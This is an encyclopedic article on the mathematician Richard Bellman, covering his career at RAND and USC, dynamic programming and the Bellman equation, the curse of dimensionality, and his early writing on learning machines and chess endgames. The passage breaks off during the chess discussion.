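# Richard Bellman: mathematician, inventor of dynamic programming and early writer on artificial intelligence

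## Who was Richard Bellman, and what course did his career take?

Richard Ernest Bellman (26 August 1920 – 19 March 1984) was an American applied mathematician best known for dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. He developed it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the United States Air Force. From 1965 until his death he was a professor at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. Engineers have used his method to guide spacecraft, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve their behaviour by trial and reward. Bellman also wrote about machines that learn and automation's effects on work, and in 1978 he published a book on artificial intelligence.

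Much of what historians know about Bellman's motives comes from Bellman himself. His autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, appeared in the year he died, about thirty years after the events that matter most here, and later accounts rely heavily on it. Where those accounts disagree, their dates mostly differ by a year or so.

### Education and war work

Bellman went to school in Brooklyn and entered City College of New York in January 1937, intending to become a theoretical physicist. In 1938 he moved to Brooklyn College. According to INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research, he moved because the hour-long journey to City College cost so much that he had no money left for lunch, even though the college charged no tuition. At Brooklyn he turned to mathematics and was one of the three students who represented the college in the Putnam competition, the national contest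 for undergraduate mathematicians. He took his BA in 1941.

That September he began postgraduate study at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, but he left after a few months, once the United States had entered the war, to teach military electronics at the University of Wisconsin. There he worked on mathematics in his own time and earned a master's degree in 1943. Yu (2024) reports in *Eye of the Hurricane*, a set of reading notes on the autobiography, that Bellman found problems by leafing through the newest issues of two American mathematics journals until something caught his interest. One result was an inequality that limits how fast certain quantities can grow, which mathematicians now call the Grönwall–Bellman inequality.

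At Wisconsin he also met the Polish mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who persuaded Solomon Lefschetz of Princeton University to take Bellman on as an instructor in an Army training programme. In December 1944 the Army drafted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project, which was developing the atomic bomb. He spent the rest of his service at Los Alamos, in a group of the Theoretical Physics Division under the physicist Robert Marshak.

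After his discharge in 1946, Bellman immediately returned to Princeton and finished his doctorate under Lefschetz in three months, a record according to Solomon Golomb's *Richard E. Bellman*, the memorial tribute of the National Academy of Engineering. Most accounts date the degree to 1946, though INFORMS gives 1947. His thesis concerned the stability of differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time. Bellman studied how their solutions behave as time runs on without limit, including whether they stay within bounds or grow for ever. Engineers face questions of stability when, for example, they want an aircraft to return to its course after a gust of wind, and Princeton was then a centre of defence-related research on such equations. Bellman expanded the work into a book, *Stability Theory of Differential Equations*, in 1953.

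Princeton kept him on as an assistant professor. In 1948 he left for an associate professorship at Stanford University, against the advice of Lefschetz and others. He had felt overwhelmed by the pressure from the many fine mathematicians at the nearby Institute for Advanced Study, and he wanted to work on problems that nobody else was about to solve. He cared most for analytic number theory, which uses the tools of calculus to study whole numbers. He was twenty-eight, with a secure post and a growing reputation in pure mathematics.

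### RAND and the multistage decision process

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military planning in peacetime. Project RAND (a contraction of "research and development") began as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. The arrangement soon became awkward, because Douglas wanted to sell aircraft to the Air Force and also housed the people who advised it on what to buy. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, still funded by the Air Force. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes a place that prized independence and liked to call itself "a university without students". Its staff included economists and psychologists as well as engineers, and they could publish much of their work openly.

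Much of that work was operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions in military, industrial and other organisations. The field had proved useful during the war, when analysts helped to plan B-29 bombing campaigns. But its methods were static, a weakness that Hounshell traces through RAND's early years. They could find the best arrangement for a fixed situation, but not for one that changed while the plan was under way.

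In RAND's first large study, staff mathematician Edwin Paxson led an attempt to calculate the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. His team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. The study relied on assumptions that Hounshell calls highly flawed, including that the whole campaign would consist of a single strike. A real campaign might involve several strikes, and aircraft lost in one would not be available for the next.

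Paxson gave Bellman his subject, multistage decision processes. In the passages of his autobiography that Stuart Dreyfus reprints in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), Bellman recalls that Paxson suggested it in the summer of 1949, when Bellman asked what RAND was interested in. By 1951 Bellman was studying an equation from the analysis of repeated strikes. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* counts the bombing study among the main motives for the theory of dynamic programming.

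In a multistage decision process, someone makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. A shopkeeper who reorders stock every week faces one, because this week's order determines what is on the shelf next week. So does a doctor who adjusts a treatment after seeing how the patient responds. The best choice at any stage depends on what is still to come, so someone who always takes the largest immediate gain may do badly overall.

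*Richard Ernest Bellman*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor archive, quotes a small example from Bellman's first book on dynamic programming, which RAND published in 1953. A particle is in one of two states, 0 or 1, and the task is to bring it into state 0 in the shortest possible time. At the start, the planner knows only the probability x that the particle is in state 1. The planner can either act on the particle, which lowers the probability from x to ax, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1, or leave it alone and find out which state it is in.

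Suppose that x is 0.8 and a is one half. Applying the first operation once reduces the probability to 0.4, and applying it again reduces it to 0.2. The probability never reaches zero, however often the planner repeats the operation, so at some point it is better to look. But a planner who looks at once will probably find the particle still in state 1, and will have used the time only to learn that. The right moment to look depends on the current probability, which depends on what the planner has done so far. The example also shows that a decision can be worth making purely for the information it brings, an idea that became important in Bellman's later work.

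Sources disagree about whether Bellman first came to RAND in the summer of 1948 or 1949. MacTutor gives 1949, but the evidence for 1948 is stronger: his autobiography has a chapter on that summer, Dreyfus calls 1949 his second summer there, and INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND* mentions documents by him from 1948 onwards. He attracted attention early, when the *New York Times* ran an article about a paper on bluffing in games that he and the statistician David Blackwell published in 1949.

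### The choice between Stanford and RAND

For several years Bellman moved between the two places. He then took a year's leave from Stanford to work on hydrogen bomb research at Princeton, where he began to consider whether to go back.

Bellman had strong reasons to stay at Stanford. He had a light teaching load, a fine house and tenure, which he reckoned was good for another thirty-eight years. Above all, he could work on analytic number theory there, as he had wanted to do since he was sixteen. But he saw both good mathematics and many applications in dynamic programming. He described the choice as one between being a "traditional intellectual" and being a modern one, "using the results of my research for the problems of contemporary society". He thought the second path dangerous because it was easy to do too much research and too little application, or the reverse, but he was confident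 that he could balance the two.

In the same passage, Bellman admits that he could not do the number theory he had hoped to do, perhaps because mathematics was not ready for it and certainly because he did not know enough. Elsewhere in the autobiography he writes of number theory that "the problems are too difficult and the victories too few". He also liked Los Angeles, and RAND would free him from teaching and committee work. So he left partly because he felt stuck in number theory, and partly because he wanted to be useful. Bellman warned that with hindsight it is not hard to find convincing reasons for any course of events, and that nobody should take such reasons too seriously, which applies to his account of his own career too.

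The move lowered Bellman's standing among pure mathematicians. Dreyfus, who worked with him at RAND and wrote a book with him, recalls that they then regarded applied mathematicians as distinctly second-class. When university departments invited Bellman to speak, he enjoyed telling them that real-world problems were mathematically harder than theirs.

He joined RAND full time in September 1952, according to Hounshell, though Golomb and one of the INFORMS pages give 1953. Bellman's own count of thirty-eight years until retirement favours the earlier date. Stanford professors retired at seventy, so he would have been thirty-two, the age he reached in August 1952.

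### Thirteen years at RAND

Hounshell considers Bellman probably the most distinguished mathematician RAND had. He was also among the most productive, and by 1962 he had written some 75 unclassified research memoranda and about 250 papers there, most of which also appeared in the open literature. His work centred on dynamic programming, and he brought much of the early work together in a 1957 book, *Dynamic Programming*. Two other methods from these years were also widely used. Invariant imbedding converts a problem whose conditions are fixed at both ends, such as the two faces of a slab with light passing through it, into one that a computer can work through step by step from one end. Quasilinearization replaces a hard nonlinear equation with a series of easier linear ones whose solutions approach the answer.

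In the mid-1950s, when American officials were searching government and its contractors for communist sympathisers, Bellman had severe trouble keeping his security clearance, which gave him access to the secret material that much RAND work depended on. Hounshell, who takes the story from Bellman's autobiography, reports that some colleagues shunned him, perhaps because they suspected him of being a communist, or because they had heard that he had identified some of his former Princeton acquaintances to the FBI as communists. The autobiography dates the affair to 1954 and describes a hearing that ended amicably, with one member of the board asking about dynamic programming. Yu writes that Bellman eventually lost his job over the affair, but this is hard to reconcile with his staying at RAND for another eleven years, and Hounshell states that he overcame the problem.

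While at RAND, he also founded the *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications*. He had a low opinion of referees, whose reports he thought would make "a fine study of psychopathology". Unusually, he let the journal's associate editors send in papers directly for publication if the editor's name appeared under the author's.

### The University of Southern California

In 1965 Bellman left RAND for USC, which made him professor of mathematics, electrical engineering and medicine. According to Bellman, when someone asked Roger Egeberg, the dean of the medical school, whether any committees had to approve the appointment, Egeberg laughed and said that the committees would agree.

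He set up a programme in applied mathematics with a two-year sequence of courses on dynamic programming, control theory (the study of how to steer a system towards a desired behaviour), invariant imbedding and mathematical biosciences. Several of his students, including Christine Shoemaker and Augustine Esogbue, became well known in operations research. Shoemaker recalled that he also won a grant to teach computer science to high school students in disadvantaged areas. An official at the National Institutes of Health offered him five million dollars' worth of computing equipment if it came from IBM, but the university wanted a Honeywell machine. Bellman thought his students should learn on a common make, and after months of argument he had no computer.

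His research moved steadily towards biology and medicine. He had already written on biological questions at RAND, and the new field suited his older interests. In a 1930s paper that Bellman came across while looking for something on number theory, W. R. Thompson asked how doctors should introduce a new drug when they do not yet know whether it is better than the old one. Doctors learn something from each patient they treat and should use it in treating the next. This is a multistage decision process in which, as in the particle problem, acting on what is known must be balanced against learning more. In 1967 Bellman became the founding editor of *Mathematical Biosciences*, which is still an important journal in its field.

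He continued to argue that mathematics needed contact with practical problems. In lectures at the University of Kentucky in 1966, he said that the field's growth "depends crucially on continuing interaction with the real world". He was well regarded abroad, especially in the Soviet Union, where more than ten of his books appeared in translation. Semyon Meerkov, a control theorist who spoke at his memorial, said that Soviet scientists probably cited him more often than Americans did. In 1966 he was invited to address the International Congress of Mathematicians in Moscow, twelve years after his security clearance had been in doubt.

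In 1973 doctors found that he had a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, but complications after the operation left him severely disabled for the rest of his life. According to MacTutor, he still wrote around 100 papers in his remaining ten years or so, as well as several books, including an introduction to invariant imbedding with G. M. Wing in 1975 and *Mathematical Methods in Medicine* in 1983. Another book, from 1980, was on analytic number theory, the subject he had given up when he left Stanford.

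Counts of his output vary slightly. One count is 619 papers and 39 books; another, which MacTutor takes from a 1986 survey by two colleagues, is 621 papers and 41 books. New books by him appeared for at least two years after his death, which may explain part of the difference.

### Honours

Bellman received most of his major awards after he moved to USC, and several after his illness. In 1970 he received the first Norbert Wiener Prize, which the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics give jointly for contributions to applied mathematics. The National Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 1977, and the National Academy of Sciences did so in 1983, the year before he died.

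Bellman won two prizes for his work on dynamic programming. In 1979 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave him its Medal of Honor for his contributions to decision processes and control theory, "particularly the creation and application of dynamic programming". In 1976 he had won the John von Neumann Theory Prize, the leading award for theory in operations research, from a committee led by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In its citation, reproduced in INFORMS's *Richard Bellman*, the committee praised him just as warmly but was more careful about credit. It honoured his "leadership" in the mathematical theory of multistage decision processes "without slighting the contributions of predecessors, collaborators or other scholars".

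## What is dynamic programming, and what did Bellman contribute?

Dynamic programming solves a multistage decision process by finding the best last steps first, then using those results to choose the earlier ones.

### Planning a route backward

Suppose a driver wants to travel from A to D as cheaply as possible. The road from A to B costs 2 and the road from A to C costs 4. The road from B to D costs 7 and the road from C to D costs 3. A driver who takes the cheaper first road goes through B and pays 9 in total. The driver can find the cheapest route by working backward from D. Finishing the journey costs 7 from B and 3 from C, so the whole trip costs 2 + 7 = 9 through B and 4 + 3 = 7 through C, and the driver should go through C.

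With two routes the backward method saves no work. But if a map has ten columns of ten towns, with a road from every town to each town in the next column, a driver who passes through one town in each column has ten billion (10^10) possible routes. The map has only 900 roads, 100 between each column and the next, and the backward method examines each road once. It records the lowest cost of finishing the journey from each town, so that cost doesn't have to be recalculated for every route that reaches the town.

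In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a 1954 survey, Bellman contrasted his method with the classical approach, which was to consider every possible sequence of decisions, calculate the result of each and pick the best. He thought this demanded too much information. People carrying out a plan need to know what to do now, given where they are, and can make later decisions when they reach them. Bellman (1956) gave an example in a short article, *Dynamic Programming*. If a process has ten stages with two decisions at each, the classical approach has to find twenty unknowns at once, while his method deals with two at a time.

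### The Bellman equation

The state is the set of facts about a system needed to decide what to do next. For the driver, it is the current town. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state, such as "from A go to C, and from B or C go to D". The value function gives the best total result obtainable from each state onward. The backward calculation produces both a policy and a value function, because finding the lowest cost from a town also identifies the road to take.

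Bellman based the method on what he called the principle of optimality: in a best plan, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If there were a cheaper way from C to D than the one in the driver's plan, switching to it would make the whole journey cheaper, so the plan could not have been the best. Bellman wrote in his autobiography that he named the principle because he kept using the same technique to derive his equations. In a passage that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman's RAND colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous. "Of course not," Bellman replied. "It's not even precise." He thought that a good principle should guide the intuition.

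In modern notation, the principle leads to this equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, V(s) is the value of the state, and r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. Σ means we multiply the value of each possible next state by its probability and add up the results, which gives the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and "max over a" means we choose the action that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

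For the driver, each cost is a negative reward and each road always leads to the same place. If we set γ to 1, so that later costs count in full, then V(D) is 0, V(B) is −7 and V(C) is −3. V(A) is the larger of −2 − 7 and −4 − 3, which is −7.

Mathematicians call a problem of this kind a Markov decision process, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Bellman considered the theory of these processes one of his own developments. A planner can often meet this requirement by adding information to the state. In *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes* (1958), Bellman considered a machine subject to random disturbances. If each disturbance depends on the one before, the machine's present condition is not enough to predict what comes next, so Bellman included the last disturbance in the state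 and could then use the same method.

The value function appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious where to begin. If the process has a last stage, the calculation begins there. For a process without an end, Bellman proposed guessing the values, putting them into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeating until they settle. Computer scientists now call this value iteration.

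Bellman thought it was often better to start by guessing a policy than by guessing values. The planner picks a simple rule, works out what it would earn, and then looks for the best first decision, assuming the rule applies afterwards. The result is at least as good as the original rule, and further rounds never make it worse. People with experience of a problem can also usually suggest a sensible policy more easily than a sensible set of values.

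### Gold mines and bombers

One of Bellman's favourite examples concerned two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single mining machine. Each time the owner uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or breaks down beyond repair and extracts nothing. The owner must decide the order in which to work the mines.

Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units of gold and Bonanza 300, and the machine takes half of the gold left in a mine each time it digs there. It survives a dig in Anaconda with probability 0.8 and a dig in Bonanza with probability 0.5. The average gain from the next dig is 40 units in Anaconda and 75 in Bonanza, so an owner who considered only the next dig would choose Bonanza.

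Bellman solved this by dividing each mine's average gain by the probability of losing the machine there and choosing the mine with the higher ratio. The ratio is 200 for Anaconda and 150 for Bonanza, so the owner should start in Anaconda. A dig in Anaconda followed by one in Bonanza yields an average of 40 + 0.8 × 75, or 100 units, while the opposite order yields 75 + 0.5 × 40, or 95. If the first dig succeeds, Anaconda's ratio falls to 100, and the owner should move the machine to Bonanza. The mathematicians Samuel Karlin and Hal Shapiro, who worked on such problems with Bellman, found that this rule fails in some more complicated cases.

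Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, traces the gold-mining puzzle to the RAND research on repeated bombing strikes that first led Bellman to dynamic programming. The machine stood for an aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, the gold for the damage it could do, and the mines for its targets. This disguise let Bellman publish the mathematics without mentioning the war plan.

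When Bellman worked on this equation in 1951, he noticed that the answer was easiest to write as a decision, which he had never seen before. Mathematicians were used to answers that were numbers or curves. His client, the Air Force, mainly wanted to know what to do, as Klein points out, so a policy was also closer to what it needed.

### From a fixed course to feedback control

Bellman first approached problems of control with the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds the best curve among all possible curves. An engineer might use it to find the path that takes a rocket to orbit with the least fuel. Mathematicians had developed it since the eighteenth century, but they had mostly used it to prove that a solution existed or to study its general form, and rarely needed actual numbers.

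Bellman needed numerical answers, and he worked through dozens of problems with Gross and another RAND mathematician, Irving Glicksberg. Even very simple problems took great ingenuity, and a small change in a problem could completely alter its solution. The calculus of variations often fixes conditions at both ends of the curve, so the mathematician has to guess a starting direction, see where the curve ends up and try again. Limits on the controls, such as an engine's maximum thrust, caused more trouble, and so did uncertainty. Bellman reluctantly concluded that the method was "not an effective tool for obtaining a solution".

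A policy avoids several of these difficulties, and engineers already used policies to control many machines. In feedback control, a device measures what a system is doing and adjusts it accordingly. A thermostat, for example, follows a rule rather than a timetable, turning the heating on if the room is colder than the chosen temperature. Bellman realised that this rule was a policy in his sense, with the room's temperature as the state. He later admitted that he should have seen the connection several years earlier. He had developed dynamic programming for processes that involve chance, and had not thought of applying it to control problems that do not.

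In the process the 1958 paper describes, the controller observes the state and chooses an action, a random disturbance pushes the system into a new state, and the controller chooses again. Earlier errors add to the total penalty, but they affect the best current decision only through the state they produced. Limits on the controls make the problem easier, because the computer has fewer actions to compare. The easiest case is "bang-bang" control, in which the controller can only push as hard as possible in one direction or the other.

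Bellman illustrated the difference with a pursuer chasing a rabbit. The pursuer can work out the whole path in advance, or look up at every stage and head for where the rabbit is now. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent if the rabbit runs in a straight line at a known, steady speed. But if the rabbit swerves, a pursuer who keeps looking is more likely to catch it.

By 1959, when Bellman and Kalaba published *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, they started from the assumption that feedback control is a multistage decision process. Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory, credited Bellman with establishing the field's fundamental idea, that a controller should calculate its action from the state. But Kalman also pointed out that in practice the controller often cannot measure the whole state and has to estimate part of it, a problem that became the subject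 of some of his own best-known work.

Bellman accepted the calculus of variations as theory and treated it as a special case of dynamic programming. In the 1954 survey he let the time between decisions shrink towards zero, which turned his equation into a differential equation, now known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. From it he derived the classical equation that Leonhard Euler had found in the eighteenth century.

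### The curse of dimensionality

Dynamic programming works well for a long series of decisions, because doubling the number of stages only roughly doubles the work. Complicated states are much harder to handle, since every new variable multiplies the number of states to consider.

In the 1958 paper, Bellman considered a system with two variables, each with about 100 possible values, which makes some 10,000 combinations. The computer had to hold three tables of that size: the values for the following stage, the new values and the policy. The largest machines of the time could do this, and he expected it to be routine within a few years. But an aircraft has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, which on the same scale would make about a trillion combinations.

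Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. He used the phrase in the preface to a 1956 report, quoted in Queen's University's *The Curse of Dimensionality*, where he warned that problems with many variables are "quite definitely not routine" to solve. A well-known illustration comes from his 1961 book on adaptive control. On a line one unit long, 100 evenly spaced points leave gaps of about a hundredth of a unit. The same spacing in ten dimensions requires 100^10, or 10^20, points. A computer that processed a billion points per second would take more than 3,000 years to go through them.

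Better algorithms can avoid the curse of dimensionality for some problems but not others. According to the entry *Curse of dimension* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, mathematicians have proved that for many problems the computation required grows exponentially whatever the algorithm. *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1997) proved that algorithms based on random sampling can avoid this growth for one class of Markov decision processes, in which the planner chooses from a limited list of actions.

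Sometimes the value function has a simple formula, so the computer doesn't need to store a table. Ye (2005), in *Lecture Note 10*, gives the example of a system that responds in direct proportion to its state and controls, with costs that depend on the squares of both. The computer then only has to find the coefficients of a quadratic formula, which for ten variables means at most 100 numbers instead of 10^20.

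### Where the name came from

In his autobiography, Bellman says he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics. RAND worked for the Air Force, which answered to Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, who according to Bellman had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research". Bellman considered the name "something not even a Congressman could object to". He chose "programming" because "planning" was unsuitable "for various reasons", and "dynamic" because it conveyed change over time and was impossible to use as an insult.

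Bellman's account of the name does not fit the dates. Wilson headed General Motors until he became Secretary of Defense on 28 January 1953, according to the Department of Defense's *Charles E. Wilson*. By June 1952 Bellman had submitted *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming* to the National Academy of Sciences, which published it that year. The date of 1950 is also doubtful, because Klein cites a 1951 memorandum in which Bellman described the method but had not yet named it. Bellman was writing some thirty years later, and he may have confused the period when he chose the name with a later one when an innocuous name was useful.

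The rest of his explanation is more believable. "Programming" was a military word for planning and had nothing to do with writing instructions for computers, which people then called coding. Bellman had met George Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, at RAND in 1948, and "dynamic programming" was a natural name for a method that extended planning over time. Americans also associated government planning with communism and fascism, and RAND's consultants sometimes looked for other words for it. That may be one of the "various reasons" Bellman left unexplained.

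### Precursors and credit

Others had solved problems by working backward before Bellman. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used similar reasoning in their 1944 book on game theory. During World War II, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an inspector decides after each item whether to accept a batch, reject it or test another item.

In occupied France, the engineer Pierre Massé had to decide how much water to release from hydroelectric reservoirs each month, when coal was scarce and nobody knew how much rain would fall. His rule was to release more if the water was worth more now than it was expected to be worth later. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak used much the same kind of equation in a 1951 study for the US Navy on when to reorder spare parts.

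Bellman acknowledged several of these debts. His 1952 paper described his approach as closely related to Wald's work and to that of Arrow and other colleagues. The earlier authors had each solved a particular type of problem, but Bellman saw that one principle applied to inventories, investment, bombing and the control of machines, and he spent years working out the mathematics and the methods of calculation.

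The von Neumann Prize committee took a similar view. In its citation, reproduced by INFORMS, it called dynamic programming "the subject he created". Arrow, who chaired the committee, was one of the predecessors and so had more reason than most to object to that description.

Bellman's name is also attached to the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network even when some links have negative weights. Lester Ford, who also worked at RAND, described the algorithm in 1956, two years before Bellman published his version.

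The Bellman equation itself is sometimes dated too late. The Chessprogramming wiki states that he introduced it in his 1958 paper on stochastic control, but the 1954 survey already contains equations of this form. One concerns an amount of money x that an investor divides into two parts, y and x − y. The parts earn g(y) and h(x − y), and they shrink to ay and b(x − y) before the next round. The best total return is

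f(x) = max over y of [g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y))]

The first two terms are the immediate reward, and the last is the value of the next state. The gold-mine equation in the same survey also includes probabilities. Neither equation has a discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Bellman had presented the survey as a lecture in September 1953. In a 1958 paper, he treated the technique as established and referred readers to his earlier work. The new part of that paper was the technique's application to feedback control with random disturbances.

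Economists used dynamic programming for inventories and production in the 1950s, but it spread widely in macroeconomics only after Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott applied it to investment in 1971. A memorial tribute from the National Academies Press lists space vehicle guidance, pest control, network routing and speech recognition among the method's uses.

### Learning from estimated values

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires knowing the rewards and probabilities and calculating a value for every state. A program that learns to play a game or control a robot usually can't do either. Reinforcement learning keeps the equation but replaces the exact values with estimates, which the program improves from experience.

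Suppose that a driver does not know the map and estimates that the journey from A to D will cost 10. The driver goes to C, pays 4, and estimates that the rest will cost 3. The experience suggests a total of 7, so the driver lowers the estimate for A, perhaps halfway, to 8.5. In general, after moving from state s to state s′ and receiving a reward r, the program makes this change:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − old V(s)]

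The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the difference between what the Bellman equation would give for this one step and the old estimate. The program needs no table of probabilities, because likely outcomes occur more often and so influence the estimate more. To choose between actions, many programs estimate a value for each combination of state and action, then usually pick the action with the highest value.

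A table of estimates would still run into the curse of dimensionality, so modern programs often use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to estimate values for states they have never encountered. This makes very large problems manageable, but the program is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, and an error in one estimate can spread to others.

The approach is still used. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes Dreamer, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. One of its networks estimates the value of each imagined situation, partly from its own estimates for the situations that follow, as in the Bellman equation.

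Some recent reinforcement learning does not use a value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, by having it write several answers to each question and rewarding those that scored above the average for that question.

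## How did Bellman come to write on artificial intelligence, and did he think computers can think?

Bellman came to artificial intelligence through control theory. In the late 1950s he began to study controllers that start with incomplete information about a system and learn more as they operate. This led him to write on problem solving, board games, instinct and consciousness. He thought machines could learn in a precise mathematical sense. He was more doubtful about language and pattern recognition, and he made fun of researchers who announced early on that their programs could think.

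### Controllers that learn

Bellman's interest in learning went back to his early years at RAND. In the autobiography passages that Dreyfus reprints, he recalls working with Hal Shapiro and Theodore Harris in the summer of 1951 on an equation from the study of learning. They wrote a long paper but never published it. According to the extracts in Yu, he became seriously interested when he came across Thompson's paper on introducing new drugs. He eventually defined learning as starting with a set of probabilities and revising them in light of observations.

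By about 1954 Bellman could handle many control problems in which the effect of every action is certain, and others in which the controller knows the probabilities. Like the usual theory, his work assumed that the controller knows the objective, the duration of the process and the effect of each action, and can measure the state exactly. When he re-examined these assumptions, he thought that none was reliably true in the real world, and he set out to drop them one at a time.

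Bellman and his RAND colleague Robert Kalaba started with unknown probabilities. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), they defined what Bellman came to call an adaptive control process, in which the controller has to estimate these probabilities from what happens. They also listed worse kinds of ignorance, which their mathematics did not cover. A controller may not know which decisions are available, how long the process will last, or even what its overall purpose is.

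In their main example, a controller tries to keep a quantity u close to zero. At each stage the system multiplies u by a fixed number a, the controller adds a correction v of limited size, and a random disturbance adds 1 with probability p and otherwise adds nothing. If the controller is given p, u is the only state it needs. If not, it starts with a probability distribution that gives a weight to each possible value of p. After each stage it revises the weights with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from new evidence.

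The state now includes a whole distribution, and no computer could store a table with an entry for every possible distribution. Such a table is unnecessary, because the revised weights depend only on the starting weights, the number of stages with a disturbance, m, and the number without one, n, not on the order of events. Three numbers, u, m and n, are therefore enough to describe the state.

Suppose the controller starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. Its estimate of p is then (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). This estimate is 0.8 both after seven disturbances in eight stages and after 79 disturbances in 98 stages. One more stage without a disturbance lowers the first estimate to 0.73 but the second only to 0.79. The new estimate can't be calculated from the old one alone, so the state needs both counts.

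With N stages left, the Bellman equation for this problem is

f_N(u, m, n) = min over v of [p̂ × (b(x + 1)² + f_{N−1}(x + 1, m + 1, n)) + (1 − p̂) × (bx² + f_{N−1}(x, m, n + 1))]

Here f is the lowest average penalty the controller can achieve, p̂ is its current estimate of p, and x = au + v is where the system goes if there is no disturbance. The number b sets the penalty for straying from zero, and when the process ends there is a final penalty equal to the distance between u and zero. If a disturbance occurs, the system moves to x + 1 and m rises by one. Otherwise it moves to x and n rises by one. The same equation covers changes in both the physical state and what the controller has learned. Researchers now call this kind of problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

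The controller in this example observes the disturbances whatever action it takes, but a doctor testing a drug learns only about the treatments that patients receive. In *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, a memorandum from his last years at RAND, Bellman noted that in many such cases the controller must also decide how much effort to put into getting information. He acknowledged that the method was hard to compute, because every unknown quantity adds to the state and his standard techniques already failed at about ten variables.

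Bellman and Kalaba considered a theory of adaptive processes essential for developing "machines that 'learn'", putting the verb in quotation marks. They saw the same pattern in physics, where experiments lead to new theories, which lead to new experiments. Later that year, in *On adaptive control processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) called the military and commercial implications of learning controllers "impressive". Researchers in the United States and the Soviet Union were keenly interested, but the theory and the devices were still at an early stage.

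### Problem solving and levels of learning

In June 1962 Bellman wrote *Dynamic programming, intelligent machines, and self-organizing systems*, a RAND paper about how people formulate and solve problems. It also appeared in the proceedings of a Brooklyn Polytechnic Institute symposium on automata, the abstract machines that mathematicians use to study computation.

In *Challenges of Modern Control Theory*, Bellman (1964) cited that paper for the idea that problem solving is itself an adaptive multistage process. A person recognises a problem, formulates it, analyses it, computes an answer, compares the answer with the facts and, if necessary, reformulates the problem. The result of each step affects what is worth doing next. Bellman thought the first step was as hard to explain as any. A mathematician has to notice that a problem can be treated mathematically, which means recognising a pattern,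 and he believed that students learn this better from examples than from rules.

The memorandum on learning also describes several levels of learning. At the lowest, a machine learns unknown quantities by improving its estimates of them. At a higher level, it discovers that its way of describing the uncertainty is too simple and replaces it. The controller that counts disturbances, for example, assumes that p never changes. If disturbances are more common in winter, further counting will not correct the mistake, and the machine must allow p to vary with the season. Bellman concluded that there must be "levels of intelligence" too, and considered the idea important for building automata.

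He did not say how to build a machine that could do this. He admitted in the same memorandum that "we have no idea at the present" how the human mind reaches a decision despite masses of data, conflicting information and imprecise criteria. He expected progress to come from understanding the physical basis of human memory.

### Chess and checkers

Board games have none of these difficulties, since the rules are exact and the goal is clear. Programmers had been working on chess and checkers for years, and Bellman thought the most successful program was the one for checkers by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. It looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions with a formula that it improved through play. Bellman wanted a method that was certain to find the best move.

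RAND issued Bellman's five-page paper *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* in 1964, and the National Academy of Sciences published it in 1965. The paper came out of his study of pattern recognition with John Richardson at the Hughes Research Laboratories in Malibu, where Bellman was a consultant.

Let f(p) be 1 if White, who is to move in position p, can force a win, 0 if the game is a draw, and −1 if White must lose. Then

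f(p) = max over White's moves, min over Black's replies, of f(position after both moves)

White picks the move with the highest value, assuming that Black will choose the reply that makes the value lowest. In principle this equation solves chess, but Bellman called it "useless computationally" because there are far too many positions. He therefore began with endings in which only kings and pawns are left.

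Kings can move back and forth, but pawns never move backward and captured pieces never return. Bellman used this difference to divide the positions into groups in which the pawns stay on the same squares and only the kings move. Each group has at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, arrangements, which a computer of the 1960s could easily hold in its fast memory. A pawn move or a capture takes the game permanently into another group.

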